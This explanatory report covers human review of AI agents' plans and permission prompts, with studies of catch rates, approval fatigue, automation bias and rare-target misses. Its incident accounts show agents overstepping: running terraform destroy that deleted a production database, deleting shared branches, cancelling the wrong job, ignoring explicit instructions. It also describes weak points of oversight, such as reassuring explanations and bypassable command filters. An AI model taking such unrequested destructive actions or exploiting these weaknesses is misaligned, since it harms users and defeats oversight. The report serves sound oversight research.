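# Human approval of AI plans: why reviewers miss danger, and whether repeated review helps

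## What is a person asked to do when an AI submits a plan for approval?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders. Many agents stop before some of these actions and wait for a person to say yes or no. This stopping point is an approval gate, and the person is the reviewer. The reviewer is often the user who asked for the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this user, who wants the task finished, must also give permission, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee what it might lead to.

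Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that, as of April 2026, 15 prompt a person for approval while the agent is running.

A permission prompt asks a person to approve one action, such as running a command or deleting a file. Plan review asks them to approve everything the agent intends to do before it starts. Most of the products that Wang and colleagues examined rely on permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of individual commands, and ChatGPT's Actions feature asks for approval of each call to an outside service. Devin, another coding agent, presents a plan for approval and later asks for separate approval of the finished code. Some products let the reviewer answer only yes or no. More often there is also an "always allow" button, which approves every later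 request of the same type, and a few products let the reviewer edit the action or attach comments.

Designers also have to decide which actions need a person's approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents set up and run scientific computing jobs. By default, the agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because doing so could change the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting any job, even if the user has switched off confirmations for routine commands.

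A plan shows the reviewer how the steps fit together but doesn't specify most of the exact commands, whereas a permission prompt shows the exact command with little context. According to Wang and colleagues, one request to reorganise a login module can set off dozens of these prompts.

### From request to click

Suppose a developer who runs a small online school asks a coding agent to move the school's website to a new cloud service and clear away whatever is left behind. The steps that follow come from *Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

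She starts in plan mode. The agent reads her files, runs a few commands to explore, and writes a plan to copy the site, create the new servers, point the domain name at them, test, and remove duplicates. Claude Code blocks edits until she approves the plan. She can approve it and let an automatic classifier check later actions, approve it and then approve the edits herself, or reject it and tell the agent what to change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The plan looks sensible, and she chooses to approve the edits herself.

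The agent then starts asking for permission, first to create a folder, then to install a package, then to change a configuration file. She says yes each time. About twenty prompts later, it asks to run `terraform destroy` and explains in one line that this will remove the duplicate resources left over from the move.

Terraform is a tool that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. It lists the resources it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. The request matches the last step of the plan she approved. But the state file on her machine also lists the live database, which holds every student's homework, and she has no copy elsewhere. If she clicks yes, the homework is gone for good. The prompt is accurate, but it does not show the contents of the state file, which determine what will be deleted.

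*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model and executes its commands, points out that the model writes the explanation in an approval request, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring reason. The paper proposes showing the software's own warning first, above the model's explanation.

Something very similar happened to Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course platform DataTalks.Club, on 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his newsletter alexeyondata, explains that he had moved to a new laptop and left his Terraform state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without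 his noticing. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one at a time. This looked logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. It deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of student submissions, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, the cloud provider, had a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion.

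Grigorev teaches Terraform, as he says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and he had explicitly told the agent to leave the live system alone. The interview also shows that, unlike the developer, he was running the agent with permission prompts switched off and gave his approval in conversation. His case is therefore evidence about the judgement a reviewer has to make, but offers little evidence about the design of permission prompts.

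Fewer people now see that prompt. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, after tests in which the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. It blocks `terraform destroy` by default, for example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

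### What sound approval requires

Approval is meaningful only if the reviewer could have rejected the plan for the right reason. To do that, the reviewer has to understand the plan, foresee some of its effects, compare those effects with what they want, and have the will and the power to refuse.

These demands are similar to those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the paper sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (the ability to change something by intervening), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of the available remedies), self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk).

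Users may overrate how well they understand their agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

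Understanding a command is not enough to foresee its effect. The developer knows what `terraform destroy` means, but to foresee what it will do, she must also know what the state file contains today. She can't learn that from the command, and she has no particular reason to look.

Only the user can judge whether a plan matches what she wants, and requests are often too vague to settle it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A reviewer has to ask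 both whether the action is the one she meant and whether the agent is allowed to take it. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to treat these as separate questions.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. When Grigorev's agent announced that it would create a hundred resources where he expected five or six, it was already creating them while he was still taking in the number, so he couldn't object in time. Even when a reviewer can refuse, a bare "no" to one deletion doesn't show whether the agent should find another route or stop deleting altogether. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% were less willing to grant permission to delete than other permissions, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. That caution helps only when the reviewer recognises what the deletion will affect, and Grigorev thought he was clearing away duplicates.

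### Three jobs for one gate

People who call for human approval do not always want it for the same reason. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers may intend for a person in an automated decision, including correcting errors, taking the blame and slowing the process down. They argue that nobody can judge whether the person improves the system without knowing which role they are meant to fill. For the approval of AI plans, three jobs matter most.

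a. Catching a danger the user did not intend. The developer wants her duplicates gone and her database intact. If the gate works, she notices that the command would delete both.

b. Putting off frivolous use, meaning a request made with little thought and worth little to the user compared with its risks. Late one evening somebody tells an agent to open accounts in her name on fifty shopping sites, to see which sends the best welcome gift. The agent has understood her perfectly. The hope is that having to stop and confirm will make her wonder whether she cares enough to hand her details to fifty companies.

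c. Stopping harmful use, meaning a request whose intended result injures others. A dismissed administrator still has his login and asks an agent to wipe his former employer's systems. The agent proposes `terraform destroy`.

The administrator's command is the same as the developer's, and he may be an excellent reviewer of it. He reads it closely, understands that the database will be lost, and approves it because that is what he wants. Asking for his approval therefore protects nobody. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he lacks fitting intentions, and they warn that an overseer with ill intent can use the position to increase risks. Only something outside his control can stop him: another person's decision, a refusal by the AI system, or an account that no longer works.

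So a measure may do one of these jobs and fail at the others. Friction is time or effort added on purpose before a user can go ahead. A compulsory ten-minute wait might make the shopper lose interest, but the developer would probably return with the same mistaken belief about the state file, and the administrator would wait. A preview is a description or simulation of what a plan would do. A notice that the command will delete the live database could save the developer's data, but it would confirm to the administrator that he has found the right command. A second reviewer chosen by the employer has some chance of stopping either of them if that reviewer examines the plan.

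### Catch rate and false alarms

We can measure how well a reviewer catches unintended danger by counting the dangerous and safe proposals they stop. For example, suppose an agent submits 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are dangerous, and the reviewer stops 5 of the dangerous ones and 20 safe ones.

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Safe proposals | 20 | 970 | 990 |
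| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous proposals that the reviewer stops, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. A false alarm is a safe proposal that the reviewer stops. Here there are 20, about 2% of the safe proposals. Because dangerous proposals are rare, even this low rate means that four out of every five stops were unnecessary. Where software does the first check, a safe proposal that it sends to a person also counts as a false alarm.

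The reviewer approved 975 of the 1,000 proposals, or 97.5%. The approval rate alone is almost useless for judging the quality of the review, because a reviewer who stopped all 10 dangerous proposals and 15 safe ones would have the same rate as one who stopped 25 safe proposals and approved every dangerous one. The number of correct decisions is no better as a measure. The reviewer in the table decided correctly 975 times, while a person who approved everything without reading it would have been right 990 times.

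Catching more dangerous proposals usually means blocking more safe ones too. Anthropic reports that the quick first stage of its two-stage classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A human reviewer who tries to be stricter faces a similar tradeoff, and stricter review also takes more time and patience.

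Real approval rates are similar to the one in the table. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suspects that many click by reflex because of approval fatigue. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But if more than 3% of proposals are dangerous, a reviewer who stops only 3% must approve some dangerous ones.

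By contrast, the same users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. But this figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans they catch. To reject a plan in Claude Code, the user keeps planning and says what should change, so a rejection may mean only that the user preferred a different design. Measuring how often reviewers catch danger requires knowing which proposals were dangerous, and ordinary usage records seldom contain that information. Researchers therefore plant dangerous proposals themselves and count how many the reviewers stop.

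## How often do people catch a dangerous action before approving it?

The largest direct measurement is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment that contained none of their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but weren't told which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

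Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also ran the same commands through Claude Code's automatic classifier, which blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
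|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The people refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Adding them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

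### Would people do better with their own work at stake?

It is hard to say whether the artificial setting made the testers more or less likely to catch a dangerous command. The developer with the school website has a database full of homework to lose, so she may well read more closely than someone who is paid to take part in a study and has nothing of their own at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, unlike hers.

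From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. The model looked for actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that did damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It found them in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions that ran under the classifier. Serious damage therefore does get through manual approval in real use. But these figures leave out the commands that users refused, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Flagged sessions are also unusual, and users who keep manual approval may be doing different work from those who don't.

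The evidence for the fall from 17% to 5% is weaker than the evidence for the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised the position of that prompt. If it was swapped in after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be mostly fast clickers, who might have missed the command at any point. Fatigue is still a likely explanation, but the experiment can't separate its effect from differences between the testers.

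Anthropic also did not publish how many safe prompts the testers refused. Without that number, we can't tell whether testers recognized the dangerous commands they refused or were refusing prompts at random. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of their permission prompts. If the testers refused safe prompts at about that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a routine one, which would mean that some of them were reading the prompts.

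It is also unclear who the participants were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text of the announcement but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, and their skill could matter a good deal. Anthropic also had an interest in how the comparison came out, since it released the result in the same post that made its classifier the default. An independent replication with a randomised position and a count of false alarms would settle most of these doubts.

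### Plainer prompts and more frequent trouble

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had requested. These included reading recent bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

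This group stopped about 60% of the overreach and let 94% of the necessary actions go ahead.

Approval rates varied widely by action. Of the 34 people, 7 approved the public post, 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 30 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. In this study, an action counted as overreach if the user hadn't asked for it, so some of the "misses" may be cases where people simply welcomed the extra help, as many would with the phone call. The deletion, which about a third of the group approved, is closer to the kind of danger that an approval gate is meant to stop.

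Several features of the study made bad actions easier to catch than they are in Claude Code. Each prompt described the action in plain language and named the data, the recipient or the amount of money. Seven of the 18 prompts were bad, so participants saw a bad one every few clicks. Participants had also answered eight questions beforehand about which actions they would want such an assistant to take, which probably made them more alert. They made only 18 decisions, which took about 142 seconds in total, or roughly eight seconds each.

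For a second group, of 44 people, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all the overreach, for the participants to review. They stopped 54% of the overreach. Seeing eight fewer harmless prompts in such a short session did not visibly help them.

### Faults that pass the tests

A careful reader could see the danger in Anthropic's commands and the overreach in Yan's prompts from the text alone, but many faults aren't visible that way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested what happens when an AI hands over work that looks right but is wrong.

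The researchers asked 36 people who knew Python to use a coding agent to build six short functions of the kind a gym might need for bookings and bills. Two functions came back correct, two had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect, a fault that the checks did not detect. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over a function, participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or edit the code themselves.

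In the billing task, for example, the agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member pays a charge and then gets all of it back, the total should be zero, but this function still counts the charge. Anyone who tried that case would see the problem, but running the example that came with the task might not reveal it.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In four more they noticed the defect but failed to fix it, so the figure would have been nearer 45% if they had only needed to say yes or no. Results varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing function, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in the same room. With other defects, the average could easily have been much higher or lower.

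After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. The rating was 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). People who had caught a defect were hardly more confident than people who had missed one, with averages of 4.30 and 4.12 in the first three tasks.

Time spent on a task was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. That doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects, since participants who found one also needed time to repair it.

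In 65 of the 71 tasks, these people did more than run the compulsory checks. In 40 tasks they investigated a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

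After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects rose from 10 out of 36 in the first round to 18 out of 35 in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they read the results more accurately. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more attentive for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

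The setting was very different from an ordinary working day. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze, the exercises were short, and four of the six functions were faulty. They also had minutes to examine each piece of code and could run it as often as they liked. A reviewer can't test `terraform destroy` this way, because running it would cause the damage the review is meant to prevent.

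### Do people spot a flawed plan?

Reviewers have to judge a plan from its description, because nobody has carried out the steps yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six everyday jobs: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote one plan for each job, and three of the six plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and about half of them could edit the plan first.

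The researchers counted a judgement as correct if the participant trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a weaker one. On the three jobs that began with a good plan, 75% to 97% of participants judged correctly, depending on the job and the version of the experiment. On the three that began with a flawed plan, 3% to 27% judged correctly.

The clearest comparison comes from the 127 participants who could not edit the plans, since they all judged identical ones. On average, about 13% of them expressed distrust across the three flawed plans, and about the same share did across the three good plans. They scored well on the good plans because they trusted nearly every plan.

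In fairness to the reviewers, a flawed plan can still work. When the assistant carried out the defective credit card plan with no human involvement, the result was right 78% of the time.

In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, one to buy euros and one to sell dollars. The plan put both into a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it dropped one of them. Participants could have caught this error, because the tutorial had explained the rule. The plan never led to the right result without an edit, yet only between 11% and 20% of the participants who could not edit it said that they distrusted it.

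Editing fixed some of these cases and made others worse. Of the 121 participants who could change the plans, 104 changed at least one. On the currency task, editing raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the alarm plan was already correct, and letting participants edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the assistant then carried it out automatically. One participant found the planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

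The study has limits. It used plans from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and took place entirely in simulation. Participants reported their trust in a plan but could not refuse it, so their answers measure approval only indirectly. Some who felt uneasy about a plan might have rejected it if given the option, and some who said they distrusted it might have approved it anyway to finish the task.

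Later work used longer documents and subtler mistakes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people five AI plans for writing tasks, each with a draft based on it. The researchers planted one plausible error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. In the raw results, participants judged the faulty plans less accurately than the clean ones, but a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants suggests the opposite, so it is unclear which kind they judged more accurately.

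Some participants only had to click "Proceed" after seeing the plan and draft. Others first had to answer questions about what the plan assumed or what would happen if an important step failed. None of these questions reliably made people less likely to accept a faulty plan, compared with only clicking "Proceed".

Separate interviews with 12 people suggest that plans get little scrutiny partly because many people judge the finished product instead when it is on the same screen. Only four read the plan first. Five went straight to the draft, and three referred back to the plan now and then. Reviewers at an approval gate have no finished product to look at, so they may pay more attention to the plan, or they may have less information to judge by.

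### What a rejected plan means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This does not show that they catch more danger in plans, because users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of complaints about agents, paraphrases a user who spent a long time reviewing plans because the agent kept proposing unnecessary components, such as a new email service when one already existed. Rejecting such a plan saves work and keeps the project tidy, but the plan was not dangerous. A user may also realise from the plan that their original request was unclear.

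Suppose users review 1,000 plans, 10 of which are dangerous, and reject 390 for reasons unrelated to danger. By chance, they will reject about 4 of the 10 dangerous plans. But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily remove the danger. If the developer sends her migration plan back because she wants a different server, the next version may have the right server and still end with the dangerous step that removes duplicates.

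Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, also found that people can stop an agent without understanding the danger. Participants watched an AI agent use websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or hidden terms, and could step in at any time. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they had never identified.

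How often this worked depended on the trick. Supervisors avoided false urgency every time and harmful default settings 80% of the time, but hidden information only 33% of the time and forced registration 25%. Compared with people who used the sites without an agent, they did better on ten of the 16 kinds of trick, equally well on four and worse on two, but they reported noticing fewer tricks. The groups were small, so the individual percentages are rough. Being quick to stop can evidently protect people who haven't seen the danger, as long as something else looks odd. Nothing about the developer's command looks odd, because it matches the plan she approved.

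### How much scrutiny an ordinary user gives

The experiments differ in what people judged and in how often they met something bad.

| | What people judged | How much of it was bad | Bad items stopped | Good items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command among routine prompts | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | About 60% | About 6% |
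| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | 4 of 6, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects | Not measured |
| He and colleagues | Whole plans, without editing | 3 of 6 | About 13% distrusted | About 13% distrusted |

The high rate in Yan's study may be partly due to the prompts, which stated the objectionable part in words that people could compare directly with what they wanted. People can decide whether an assistant should read their private messages without knowing how it works, but to find the fault in the currency plan, participants had to remember and apply a rule about steps and actions. The frequency of bad proposals may also have kept people looking for trouble in Yan's study, but it doesn't seem to explain the high rate alone, since half of the plans in the study by He and colleagues were flawed and participants trusted almost all of them.

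The developer has neither advantage. Her dangerous prompt arrives after some twenty harmless ones, and what makes it dangerous is in a file the prompt doesn't show. She does care about her database, while the testers had no reason to care about theirs. Even so, these results give little reason to expect ordinary users to catch most dangers like hers. At the testers' rate, a reviewer would stop one or two of every ten dangerous proposals.

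That estimate also assumes that someone answers the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents working with people's files, examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

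The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave more scrutiny to requests that seemed risky and stepped back as they grew more confident in the agent. This is a sensible use of limited attention if people can tell when they need to look harder. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who had just missed a defect felt sure that their code was right, so doubt would not have prompted them to check again.

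## Why does a competent reviewer miss the danger?

A reviewer can approve a dangerous command without being tired. If the developer with the school website received her `terraform destroy` prompt first thing in the morning, before any others, she could still easily approve it, even though she knows the tool and wants to keep her database. Approving many requests wears down attention, but other causes operate before that happens, and several affect experts too.

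### The prompt shows a command, not its effect

A command's effect often depends on files that the approval prompt doesn't show, as with the developer's state file. The difficulty of telling what a command will do from its text also contributed to the 31 reports of uninformative prompts in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

Some approval prompts are too complicated. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex agent to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and then searched the file for the old and new words. The edit was harmless, but the user had to pick it out of the surrounding code. One of the response options would also have let the agent use the same editing command again without asking.

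Other prompts are too short to show the danger. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code is in the file `setup.py`. `cargo build`, which builds Rust programs, can run a script hidden in a third-party component, and that script could read the user's private login key. The command looks the same whether or not the component is malicious.

Even a careful reviewer can't tell a safe request from a dangerous one if both produce the same prompt and she sees nothing else. She can stop more of the dangerous requests only by stopping more of the safe ones, so her catch rate on those prompts will be no better than her false alarm rate. Software that judges commands by their wording has the same difficulty, and it contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. A filter may block `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, but allow a line of Python that deletes the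 same file.

The 31 reports show that uninformative prompts cause trouble, but they don't show how often. All 290 reports are public accounts of harm or security flaws, so they leave out the prompts that led to good decisions.

A reviewer can open `setup.py` and read it, but that turns a decision of a few seconds into several minutes of work, or more if the script calls other scripts. So many reviewers look for something quicker to check.

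### Tests, plans and good prose

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them every day. Several assumed that if the agent's plan was good, the finished work was good too. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't matter.

This works only if the agent follows its plan. Another participant complained that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. In the study of file misuse, agents ignored an explicit instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session. An approved plan could drop out in the same way.

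Developers also relied on passing tests. One always asked the agent to run tests and show the results, because they were easier to review than the code. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code repairs by AI agents, found that repairs repeatedly passed the tests without making the code secure.

Reviewers can run extra tests and still miss the danger. Most participants in the gym-software experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues went beyond the checks they were given. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that those who confidently missed faults did so because they ran generic checks instead of ones that would expose a particular fault. For example, a person would find the billing defect only if they thought to test a refund.

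Skimming was also common. One developer read the agent's reasoning, glanced at the changes, and was satisfied if they matched. But the same agent produced both, so if it had misunderstood the task, both could be wrong and still match. Another participant estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time while sounding very confident. Good writing adds to the difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

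Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can keep up with everything a fast agent produces. Some participants did read every line, at least for software that other people depended on. The interviews don't show how often a shortcut causes a reviewer to miss a fault. Also, 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developer could use all of these shortcuts and find nothing wrong. Her plan is sensible, the new site passes its tests, and the command matches the last step of the plan. The agent's explanation is clear and, as far as the agent can tell, true.

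### Automation bias

People can also make mistakes when they have all the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of searching and judging for oneself. The reviewer sees the machine's answer before she has formed her own, and she may stop looking once she finds something that fits it.

An experiment in breast screening shows how strong the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

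| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right.

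The figures don't measure how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Because every image came with a suggestion, we also can't use the table to separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by correct ones.

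In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

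A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, when software screens commands before a person approves them, the reviewer may also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

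But people don't always follow a machine's advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on a set of difficult medical cases, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%, about the same as physicians who could not (74%). Those who could consult it evidently passed up much correct advice. In one experiment, wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians believed it came from an AI or from a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

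AI assistance can also improve overall results while making people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening.

The pull may be stronger at an approval gate than in a radiology department. The radiologists had to choose a category themselves, while the developer is only asked to approve a plan the agent has already made.

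### Rare dangers and reliable machines

Most proposals are safe, and reviewers learn to expect that. Such an expectation can make people miss far more of the rare things they are looking for, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. When tools were rare, they were also much quicker to decide that an image contained none.

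One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when nearly every image is empty, because stopping early is then nearly always right. They may also want stronger evidence before they call something a target, or pay less attention to the features of things they seldom find. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this low-prevalence effect, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

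Reviewers are also more likely to miss a kind of danger that is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent can do damage in many ways, so even a reviewer who occasionally sees dangerous commands may never have seen a particular kind before.

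*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people again answered faster and missed more when targets were rare, but missed far fewer when they could correct their answers. This is little help to a reviewer who approves `terraform destroy`, because the command can delete infrastructure before the reviewer notices the mistake.

These experiments used pictures, and reading a command is a different task. But the reason for stopping early applies to both, and it implies that reviewers will watch a more reliable AI less closely. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for a worker who checks an AI's drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible, including time lost later to missed errors.

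In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and c minutes if she doesn't. She should keep checking as long as another minute is likely to save more than a minute later. That gives a best checking time of

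V = κ × ln(q/q\*), where q\* = κ/(c − R).

If the AI's error rate is below the threshold q\*, checking costs more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. The threshold is then about 0.85%, and the formulas give these results:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts that still contain an error |
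|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

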